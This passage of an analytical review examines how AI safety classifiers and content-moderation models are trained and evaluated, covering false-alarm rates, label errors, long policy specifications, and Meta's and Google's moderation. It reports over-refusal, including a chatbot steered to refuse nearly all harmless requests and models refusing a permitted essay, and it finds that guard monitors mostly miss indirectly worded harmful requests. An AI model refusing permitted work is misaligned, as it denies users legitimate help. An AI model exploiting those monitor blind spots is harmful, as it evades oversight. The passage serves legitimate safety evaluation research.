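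A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes requests for each topic, then writes harmful and harmless responses. The topic and instructions determine the intended label. Another model removes accidental refusals, and a program translates and rephrases the text to create variations. The team then trains one classifier for users' requests and another for the main model's responses, adding ordinary harmless text to both training sets.

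Intended labels can be wrong here too. The team excluded one set of machine-generated attacks because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the labels noisy.

Sharma and colleagues measured false alarms on several kinds of material:

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38% beyond the model's own refusals |
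| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% beyond the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test at graduate level | 26% |

The first figure represents only about 19 conversations. The false alarms are concentrated in conversations near the subject of the policy, so the rate can be high for chemists even when it is low on general traffic.

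Wrong labels are probably not the main cause of the false alarms on exam questions. When the team compared classifiers of different sizes at the same level of protection, the larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless questions. If the classifiers had learned from the training labels that advanced chemistry was harmful, the larger ones should have learned this at least as well.

When examples generated from the harmless half of the policy were removed from the training data, but ordinary harmless text was kept, the classifiers caught far fewer harmful requests at a fixed limit on false alarms. In early experiments, adding topics that a previous classifier had wrongly blocked and training again also reduced false alarms.

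A guard model can also inherit an implicit concept of harm from the model it is built on. Sharma and colleagues used the same data to train classifiers starting from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The version without any safety or assistant training produced the best classifiers. The version trained to be helpful and harmless produced worse ones, which the team attributes to a conflict between that version's definition of harm and the policy's. For example, it might treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, while the policy covers only chemical weapons. But the version with further training to be helpful regardless of harm also produced worse classifiers than the first, so excess caution can't be the whole explanation.

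In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same method to generate data for a wider policy that also covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Claude traffic in December 2025. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but most of the drop seems to come from other changes, such as stricter limits on false alarms. The older design refused 0.073% of traffic in their own comparison.

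One of their experiments comes close to testing whether a trained model inherits label errors. They trained a small classifier once on the intended labels and once on graded labels from a larger classifier, and the two versions performed similarly. However, the larger classifier had also learned from this kind of generated data, so the two sets of labels probably shared many errors. They also published only an overall result, with no human-labelled test by category.

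The small classifier flagged more harmless scientific requests than the conventional classifiers did, although the team had set all of them to refuse the same share of WildChat. Classifiers with the same number of false alarms on general conversations can therefore differ in which users they wrongly flag.

### A student that did not copy its teacher

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, report an apparent counterexample to inheritance. They made a chatbot refuse almost everything, even a request to explain who Larry Page is, by adding a fixed pattern associated with refusal to its internal activity. They then used this chatbot as a teacher, training an unaltered copy to imitate its refusals of harmful requests.

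The table gives the share of 805 harmless instructions that each version refused, according to a search for typical refusal phrases.

| Model | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 4.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 2.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 1.2% | 99.9% |

The students stayed close to the original models, although refusals nearly doubled in the two Qwen models. The phrase search may exaggerate this increase, since it counts any response containing words such as "illegal" as a refusal.

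The result provides little evidence about guard models because the students never trained on the teacher's mistakes. The training set consisted of 100 harmful requests, for which refusing was correct. The method also adjusted the probabilities of only 50 words or word fragments, which limited what the students could learn. The students could already answer harmless questions before training, and the training set contained no examples of refusing them.

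A guard model, by contrast, has to learn to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and normally needs examples of both. A labelling model as cautious as this teacher would label nearly all the harmless examples harmful. A fairer test would be to train a classifier on an over-cautious model's labels for both kinds of prompt, then count its false alarms on human-labelled text.

### Errors shared with the guarded model

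A guard model's mistakes matter most when the main model makes the same mistake. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests, and the main model refuses 900 and answers 100. A guard that catches 90% of the refused requests and 30% of the answered ones has a recall of 84%, but 70 harmful requests still get answered.

Karne (2026) measured this difference in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 647 harmful requests in several wordings. He tested four guard models and three monitors that read the main model's internal activity, each set to flag 1% of harmless conversations. All seven caught a larger share of the requests that the main model refused than of those it answered. In the least explicit wording, which the main model answered most often, the share caught was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for refused requests as for answered ones.

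The main model and the monitors seem to share the weakness of treating explicit wording as a sign of harm. Combining two monitors helped little because they often missed the same requests. Some of this overlap may come from shared training data, since four of the seven monitors (WildGuard and all three internal monitors) relied on examples from WildGuardMix.

Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in several wordings, from indirect to explicit, all with the correct label. Recall on held-out requests that the main model answered rose from 24% to 98%. Without the variations in wording, the same data raised it only to 42%. Although the new examples improved recall, the study doesn't trace the original low recall to training labels.

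The guard also began to flag more harmless text. Adding harmless requests with the same range of wordings reduced these false alarms, and the final version still caught 89% of the requests that the main model answered. Harmless prompts from a standard over-refusal test were correctly labeled, but adding them taught the guard to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety, which removed its gains on other benchmarks.

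## Labelling from long written specifications

Most of the labelling models described so far had a short policy or none. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 no definition of harm. Casanova and colleagues added brief definitions, which corrected only about a third of errors. Two careful readers of a short definition can label the same conversation differently because each has to guess what it leaves out.

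Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that such gaps cause much of the disagreement over harm labels. They also argue that a policy long enough to close the gaps is too long for people to keep in mind, but that a large language model can reread all of it for every conversation. Both work at Cisco AI Defense, which sells safeguards for AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

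### A 300-line definition of harassment

Berlin and Swanda write a separate specification, which they call a constitution, for each category of harm. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. It counts a conversation as harassment only if there is a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour, such as threats or a sustained campaign. The requirement for a real target excludes swearing at the chatbot, which is a machine, and a request for a convincing bomb threat that names no victim.

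The rest of the document covers types of behaviour, boundaries with neighbouring categories such as hate speech, worked examples, and rulings on borderline cases that the team has investigated. It also sets a cautious threshold for harassment, under which raters should flag a conversation only when all three conditions are unambiguously present.

The team writes a specification by merging a short public description, a workbook of human reviewers' rulings, and the prompt the company's software already uses. These sources sometimes conflict, for example on whether criticism of a public figure's performance counts as harassment, so the team has to choose an answer.

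Each conversation gets two labels per category. The intent label records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and the content label records whether harmful material appeared.

| Conversation | Harmful intent | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the assistant refuses | Yes | No |
| A user makes the same request, and the assistant writes the message | Yes | Yes |
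| A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse of a real person | No | Yes |
| A user asks what counts as harassment at work, and the assistant explains | No | No |

A public chatbot might block only harmful content, while a company's security team might also want to log harmful intent when the model refused. A single label for the whole exchange, like the one Aegis 2.0's annotators gave, can't serve both purposes.

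### Turning disagreements into rules

The team tests a specification by having models from different companies label 200 to 300 conversations per category. When the models disagree, an AI agent looks for the passage in the specification that left the case unclear and drafts a correction. A person accepts, changes or rejects the correction. The models then label the same conversations again to check that the correction worked and caused no new errors. One correction established that a threat quoted in a news report does not count as harmful content.

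He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, also treat disagreement as a sign of unclear rules, and borrow from how courts and agencies handle vague laws. Five open models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 short rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Telling all the models to interpret a rule in the same way, such as narrowly, usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules.

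They measure disagreement about a conversation by the entropy of the labels:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the share of judges who give label y. With base-2 logarithms, five judges who all agree have a D of 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The aim is to find the wording that minimises

(highest D in any conversation) + λΩ

where Ω is a penalty for undesirable rules, such as ones that stray too far from the original, and λ sets its weight. The penalty is necessary because a rule that called every conversation safe would produce no disagreement at all. Berlin and Swanda instead rely on the human reviewer to reject corrections that change what a category means.

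A long specification does not guarantee that models will agree on labels. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models all of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses and the other two models flagged about 36%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.42. When a response explained a simplified method for assessing loans, one judge accepted it as educational, while another considered it financial advice that needed a disclaimer.

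These queries were written to set two values against each other, so they were harder than ordinary traffic. But the disagreements helped locate difficult parts of the document. When five OpenAI models gave very different responses to a query, the judges, by majority vote, found fault with all five in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when the responses were similar. Zhang and colleagues traced such cases to contradictions and vague wording in the document.

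### Three people and three models with the same text

Berlin and Swanda gave specifications for three categories to four human annotators and three models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both groups labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench. The table shows how often three of the annotators, or the three models, did not all agree on intent. The last two columns give these rates as approximate numbers of conversations.

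| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 | People, conversations | Models, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 | 17 | 15 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 | 118 | 33 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 | 9 | 5 |

On harassment, the models' advantage is about two conversations. Only non-violent crime shows a large gap, and disagreement over piracy may explain most of it. One published example, a request to download a copyrighted film for free, represents about 100 similar cases. Only one of the four annotators flagged it, although the specification covers piracy. If that annotator was among the three in the comparison and voted the same way each time, these cases account for about 100 of the 118 splits. The three annotators would then have split on only about 18 other conversations, while the models split on 33 in total.

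A reminder that piracy counts as a crime might therefore have removed most of the gap. The annotators' reading was also understandable, because the same specification treats "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information.

The human majority and the model majority gave different intent labels in 91 cases. Berlin and Swanda found two recurring annotator errors in these cases. Annotators treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so when they labelled a conversation as financial harm, they did not also label it as non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming text without checking the conditions, for example by flagging a death threat with no identifiable victim.

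The first error may come from the design of the task rather than the length of the text. The annotators had to consider all the categories together, whereas each model answered a yes-or-no question about one category at a time. People who were asked about one category at a time might not make this mistake.

The format may also suit models better than people. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, recommended that policies written for models define their terms, use granular categories and state exclusions explicitly, much as the Cisco specifications do. They acknowledged that such policies can be too repetitive for people to read easily. They also found that models at the time tended to "lose the plot" when instructions were long, but this seems to be much less of a problem for the large models of 2026.

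Berlin and Swanda say that better training would probably reduce the annotators' second error, but that policies change too often to retrain everyone after each revision. They concede that they can't fully determine whether the models' advantage comes from applying the rules more consistently or from having the whole document in view during each decision.

People who know a policy well can apply it consistently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two of the researchers labelled 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy categories and reached a kappa of 0.81.

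### The 57-fold fall in disagreement

For a more realistic test, Berlin and Swanda used conversations from WildChat. For each category, they took 200 that their software flagged as suspicious and 1,000 that looked harmless. Six models labelled these conversations once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full specification. The table shows how often each model's intent label differed from Claude Opus 4.6's, per 1,000 conversations.

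| Model | Harassment, paragraph | Harassment, full specification | Hate speech, paragraph | Hate speech, full specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 15.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The largest reduction, from 22.9 to 0.4, is the 57-fold fall the paper highlights. Hate speech had less room for improvement because the paragraph already settled most cases.

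The rates are weighted to match the company's traffic, in which suspected harassment makes up only 0.88% of conversations. If two models disagree on *s* of the 200 suspicious conversations and *h* of the 1,000 harmless-looking ones, the published rate is

1,000 × (0.0088 × s/200 + 0.9912 × h/1,000) ≈ 0.044s + 0.99h

A rate of 0.4 therefore means about 9 disagreements, all among the suspicious conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rate of 1.0 most likely means about 23 disagreements, also all among the suspicious conversations, because a disagreement on a harmless-looking one would have produced a much wider margin of error. On harassing content, the same calculation gives about 34 disagreements out of 200. Berlin and Swanda report as few as 16 harassment positives under the specification, so Opus and GPT-5.4 may disagree about more conversations than they both flag.

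The specification removed nearly all the disagreements over ordinary conversations. Many had arisen because the paragraph did not exclude fiction or hostility towards the AI, so the longer text should reduce over-flagging on live traffic. It was much less successful at resolving disagreements over suspicious conversations. Part of the fall in disagreement may be automatic, because a strict specification makes every model flag fewer conversations, and two models that each flag one conversation in 1,000 can disagree on at most two in 1,000.

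Independent evidence also links detailed policies to less over-flagging. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, adding detailed rules to Bluesky's short label descriptions roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best model still reached an F1 of just 0.60, on a sample with about two dozen unsafe posts. When two models had to cite the rules behind their decisions on another sample, 40% of the policy's 177 rules were cited by neither model, though some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts.

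A long policy helps only if the model can apply it. When GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models, disagreed with Opus about whether a conversation had harmful intent or content, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not in 93% of cases. Nano matched harmful keywords but ignored the exclusions that followed, and it treated fictional characters as real targets.

Factors other than model size also affect agreement. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B came close to the large models in most comparisons. But Shieldstral, another guard model that accepts custom policies, flagged 34% of random posts under Bluesky's policy. Its general-purpose base model flagged about 10%, and people considered only 2.7% unsafe.

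### Unanimous labels can be wrong

A panel of models can look more consistent because its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of conversations. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second, all three mislabel the same 6% of conversations, and their remaining errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
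| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 90% |
| Conversations without a unanimous label, per 1,000 | 270 | 115 |
| Share of unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 6.8% |

The second panel agrees more often, but its unanimous labels are about 50 times as likely to be wrong.

Using models from different companies may not prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The study did not cover content moderation, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

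Models can agree on what may be a mistake. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Model Spec's rule about presenting any point of view, but the case is debatable because the Model Spec also requires factual accuracy.

Berlin and Swanda compared the harassment labels with human ones on HarmBench. Under the first version of the specification, the labels missed 26 of about 40 conversations that people considered harassment. Seventeen of the 26 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. That version excluded political criticism of public figures, which probably explains many of the misses, but all four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. After several rounds of corrections, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.65, although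 the labels still missed 48% of what people called harassment.

Berlin and Swanda treat closer agreement with the annotators as an improvement here, but elsewhere in the paper they count flagging political criticism of public figures as an annotator error. The two positions can be compatible, because inventing a defamatory claim goes further than criticism. But someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether the annotators misapplied it or the policy was too narrow. The human labels revealed this problem, which comparing the models would have missed if every model had followed the exclusion in the same way.

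### How suspicious to be of the user

With the full specifications, the three large models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found most of it ambiguous. In those cases, each model had relied on a different passage of the same document, and a human reader could settle the label only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

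One user, for example, asked how to build a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on their own equipment "for learning" and make it as hard to detect as possible. Five of the six models flagged the request, while Opus treated the purpose as educational. The specification allows requests with a plausible lawful purpose, but a wish to avoid detection suggests a criminal one. Berlin and Swanda call the case ambiguous despite the majority label.

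The team hoped that the caution level would settle such cases, but models interpret "high" and "moderate" differently. People also find similar cases hard. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two researchers reviewed posts on which two models disagreed and chose the better decision. Their kappa was only 0.27. When building a training set, it may be safer to send these cases to the policy's owner than to use the majority label from several models.

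Berlin and Swanda also acknowledge that the same model can label a borderline conversation differently when asked again, and that current models may struggle as the list of exceptions grows. They add that disagreement between models may not reveal rare problems, and that some of the AI-drafted corrections mislead the human reviewer. They have not released the specifications because they describe harmful behaviour in detail, so other researchers can't repeat the comparison with the same text.

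### A small model trained on contradictory policies

Running a large model on every message is slow and expensive. The company Zentropi has trained a much smaller model, CoPE, to apply whatever policy it receives. Zentropi's co-founder Dave Willner argues that even leading models tend to label content according to their own safety training, while CoPE applies the policy without strong assumptions (Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*). Zentropi's business is a labelling platform built on CoPE, so he too has a commercial interest.

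*CoPE* describes writing a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and then four more versions of each, from very permissive to very strict. Some areas also had versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the policy protected a particular group. The training data pair the same posts with different policies, and the correct label depends on the policy.

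For example, a broad hate speech policy might forbid microaggressions, while a narrow one might forbid only violent threats against a few groups. A model that always labels microaggressions the same way will be wrong under one of these policies.

The method works only if each policy leads to a clear answer. To find unclear wording, the team had Claude 3 Opus rephrase a policy without changing its meaning, then used a labelling tool based on GPT-4 to apply both versions to the same posts. Reviewers examined the posts with conflicting labels and revised the policy, repeating this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. Because the same tool produced both sets, this check would have missed any misreading that GPT-4 made under both wordings.

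The first CoPE model, with 9 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.91 on its developers' own hate speech test, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o. Both scored 0.84 on an outside dataset. Both did worst on harassment, where CoPE scored 0.73 and GPT-4o scored 0.30.

The documentation for Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, a newer version released in May 2026, compares it with more recent models on policies and posts that were not in its training data. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of violations that the model flags. The first three columns are averages over the seven areas, and the last is the average F1 without toxicity.

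| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 26B, CoPE-B's base model | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

GPT-5.4 and Opus caught more violations than CoPE-B but raised more false alarms. On harassment, Opus caught 98% of violations, but only 44% of its flags were correct. CoPE-B was trained from Gemma 4, so comparing those two models gives the best evidence that the training helped. CoPE-B had the same average recall as Gemma 4 and higher precision.

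CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from toxicity, where it scored 0.80 against 0.58. Zentropi describes its toxicity policy as unusual, and *CoPE* defines the category narrowly as incivility towards other people in the conversation. A model using a broader concept of toxicity would flag too much under this policy, so the result fits Willner's argument. But the toxicity test appears, from the published recall figures, to have had only about 33 violations, too few for a precise comparison.

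Zentropi also wrote the test policies, and language models helped produce the reference labels, so the test may favour CoPE's way of reading a policy. The company has tested the model mainly in US English and has not finished checking it for bias. ROOST, a non-profit that shares open safety tools, added the new version to its collection but noted that safety teams lack reliable benchmarks for models that accept a user's own policy. An independent test would need policies that no model developer wrote and labels from the people who enforce those policies.

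## Evidence from advertising and social media platforms

Large online platforms employ people to enforce a written policy on real content, so they can compare a model's labels with the judgments of the people who know the policy best. Google has published one such experiment, on advertisements, in enough detail to analyse. Meta has handed much of the moderation on Facebook and Instagram to language models but has released only a few summary figures on their accuracy.

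### How Google picked ads for expert review

Krause and Chang wanted to train small models to recognise ads that break Google's rules, using as few expert labels as possible. They gave a language model a short description of the forbidden content, such as clickbait, and had it label a large collection of ads. The model missed many violations, but experts had time to correct only a few hundred labels. A program chose the ads for them in four steps:

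1. It grouped the ads that the model had labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and did the same for the ads labelled harmless.
2. It looked for clickbait clusters that overlapped with harmless ones.
3. In each overlap, it found the pairs of ads that were most alike but had opposite labels.
4. If there were too many pairs for the experts to review, it preferred those that covered a wider range of ads.

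Suppose the model labels the ad "Doctors hate this knee trick" clickbait and the ad "The knee trick doctors won't mention" harmless. Expert labels for the two ads would either correct one of the model's labels or show that the policy draws a line between them. An expert label for an ordinary shoe ad would teach the model little.

The team trained the model on a random part of the expert labels, tested it on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model.

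This method can overlook consistent errors, the kind that a trained model is most likely to learn. If the model approves every ad for a fake investment course, those ads may have no close neighbours with the opposite label, in which case the program won't send them to the experts.

### Training on expert labels instead of crowd labels

Krause and Chang tested two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model on an easier and a harder task. They trained each model once on about 100,000 crowd labels and once on expert labels, about 400 for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. They tested the models on further expert labels, roughly 250 for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. The table shows Cohen's kappas.

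| Comparison | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

With expert labels, the larger model agreed with experts almost as well as the crowd workers did. About 40% of the ads in the expert sets broke the policy. Assuming the model flagged the same share, its raw agreement with experts on the easier task rose from about 69% to 79%, compared with 91% between two experts.

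The test sets were small. The larger model's gain was 0.20 on the easier task, with a margin of error of about 0.16, and 0.15 on the harder task, with a margin of about 0.22. The gain on the easier task is therefore probably real, but the gain on the harder one could be due to chance. These margins treat the two scores as independent, and would probably be narrower if both versions labelled the same ads.

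The crowd and expert sets also differed in the ads they contained, not only in who labelled them. About 95% of the ads in the crowd sets were harmless, while the expert sets had a much higher share of violations and consisted of ads chosen because they were hard to tell apart. Either difference could have helped the model, even if the labels were equally good.

A model that copied the crowd workers perfectly would have scored 0.59 on the easier task, but the larger model trained on their labels scored only 0.36. This suggests that labelling errors were only part of the problem and that much of the shortfall had another cause, such as the rarity of violations in the training data or the model's small size.

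Google could have separated these causes by training a model on crowd labels for the ads that the experts reviewed. It seems to have had those labels, since it calculated the crowd workers' agreement with experts. Ferrao and colleagues gained little from replacing only the labels, so Google's choice of ads may have mattered a great deal.

Krause and Chang report that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts agree at a kappa above 0.8. The experts on the harder task had a kappa just below 0.8.

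### Why the models stayed below the experts

Both models stopped improving before they reached the experts' level of agreement, and Krause and Chang do not explain why. Model size is a likely cause, because the smaller model gained almost nothing from the expert labels. Google's larger production models reportedly kept or improved their quality with up to 10,000 times less data, but the company has not published kappas for these models.

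The scores were also lower because the test items came from the same overlapping clusters as the training examples, so most were ads that had been hard for a model to classify. The kappas for the models and the crowd workers therefore don't measure how well either group would do on ordinary ads.

The experts may also have relied on knowledge that a few hundred labels can't convey, such as past rulings on similar ads. Training a much larger model on the same labels would help distinguish these explanations. If it matched the experts, the small models' size was the main obstacle, but if it did only about as well as the small models, the labels or instructions probably left out necessary information.

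### How Meta produces expert labels

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why expert labels are scarce at Meta. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples, which define the correct answers. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several weeks. Expanding the set to a few thousand labels takes several months and raises the cost at least tenfold.

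To make do with fewer labels, the team used reinforcement learning. The model answers each example several times, and training makes the better answers more likely. The method scores each answer by its advantage:

advantage = (reward for the answer − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Models trained this way with 200 to 661 examples often matched or beat models trained directly on tens of thousands of labels.

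In one test, the team had an 8-billion-parameter model answer each of 677 examples six times. Its answers were inconsistent on 61 of them. Training on only those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set.

The formula helps to explain this. Suppose a correct label earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If three of six answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1, so the model learns to prefer the correct label. If all six are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the example.

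The model was wrong all six times on 76 examples. Some of these examples may have had incorrect expert labels. In others, the model's implicit concept of harm may have contradicted the policy, and a developer would most want to correct those errors. Giving the model more attempts during training makes it more likely to produce at least one correct answer. Meta's method also rewards the quality of the reasoning, which could help when all of the model's labels for an example are wrong.

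Liu and colleagues describe their approach as capable of surpassing average human performance, but the main text gives no human score for comparison.

### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". The company was also using them to remove posts from reviewers' queues when it was highly confident the posts broke no rules. In March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would deploy more advanced systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

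The change went further than these announcements suggested. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2026 that language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company hoped to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to ifeng Tech's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

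Meta defended the change in a statement to the *Guardian*, quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The company said that the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing its rules and found 10% more actual violations.

Employees have described a less successful rollout. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that some told the *Financial Times* that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance, which the company denies. In November 2026, employees told the *Guardian* that the systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often wrongly removed posts. They also said users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected because some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former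 size.

These accounts are anonymous and contain no error counts, so they can't show whether the models make more mistakes than the reviewers they replaced. The complaint about languages is plausible, since academic comparisons have also found weaker agreement in languages with less material online. Meta says its systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

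The company's average and the employees' accounts could both be correct. In this invented example, people and a model review the same posts:

| Language of the posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 56 |
| Other languages | 20 | 31 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 55% more outside English.

### What Meta's comparison leaves out

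Meta's statement gives relative changes without the original error rates. Suppose people find 900 violations in a sample and the model finds 990, or 10% more. If the sample contains 1,000 violations, the under-flagging rate falls from 10% to 1%. If it contains 3,000, the rate falls only from 70% to 67%.

The statement does not describe the sample either. Platforms often use small models for easy cases and reserve large ones for ambiguous content, according to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*. Meta may have compared its models with people on all kinds of posts, or only on those that were difficult for older systems.

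An average could also hide poor results in some categories. The table below, calculated from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), shows how much the company already relied on automation in the European Union in the first half of 2025. The figures cover ordinary posts and every kind of automation, including software that recognises copies of banned images.

| Category | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
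|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 0.15 million | 68% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

People still made most of the removals for bullying and incitement, where a reviewer often has to distinguish a threat from a joke between friends. Results for these categories would be especially informative, but Meta's two averages do not show them separately.

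It is also unclear who decided which answers were mistakes. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deploying the system. Meta has not said whether those reviewers supplied the reference labels for the 13% and 10% figures.

The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online. If the same experienced reviewers decided those appeals and supplied the reference labels, the models had an advantage over the ordinary reviewers in matching those labels, even where the experienced reviewers misread the policy. A fairer test would use new posts labelled by the people who wrote the policy.

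Meta regularly publishes estimates of the precision of its enforcement actions. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. For these estimates, people label a sample of the affected posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that sometimes two people review a post and a third settles any disagreement.

In December 2024, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, so accuracy seems to have improved. But in early 2025 the company also switched off some faulty automated systems and began requiring more confidence before removing a post. The precision figures combine decisions by people, language models and older software, so they can't show how much the language models contributed.

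Changes in the reference labels can also look like changes in the content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because the company changed its reviewers' training and procedures. Meta also said it would use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports.

In its next report, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. If AI also helped produce the newer estimate, part of the fall could come from the change in measurement, especially if the models used for measurement and enforcement miss the same content.

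The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, have asked the company to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

### How posts and ads differ from chatbot conversations

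A platform's model often receives more than the text it labels. Liu and colleagues' published sample prompt includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. This information could help a model classify a slur as an attack or a reclaimed term. Meta's ad review also covers images, video, targeting and the page the ad links to, according to disinfocode.eu, a site for platforms' reports on disinformation.

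Platforms also review content for a different purpose. They mainly decide whether the public should see something that a person or company has written, while a guard model may have to judge what a user intends to do with an answer that doesn't exist yet. Someone who asks a chatbot for a threatening letter may need it for a novel, but a moderator who finds the same letter addressed to a real person on Facebook has much less doubt about the harm.

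Platforms also receive corrections that chatbot developers may lack. Users can report harmful public posts that the model missed, and people can appeal when the model wrongly removes their posts. A harmful answer in a private conversation with a chatbot may never reach anyone who would report it.

Good agreement on posts or ads doesn't show that a model would label conversations well, because a conversation may not contain the same evidence. Meta describes a system that detected a fake sporting goods shop from its real logo, unusually low prices and suspicious web address. If the scammer had asked a chatbot to write the shop's sales page, a guard model might have received only a request for text about discounted running shoes.
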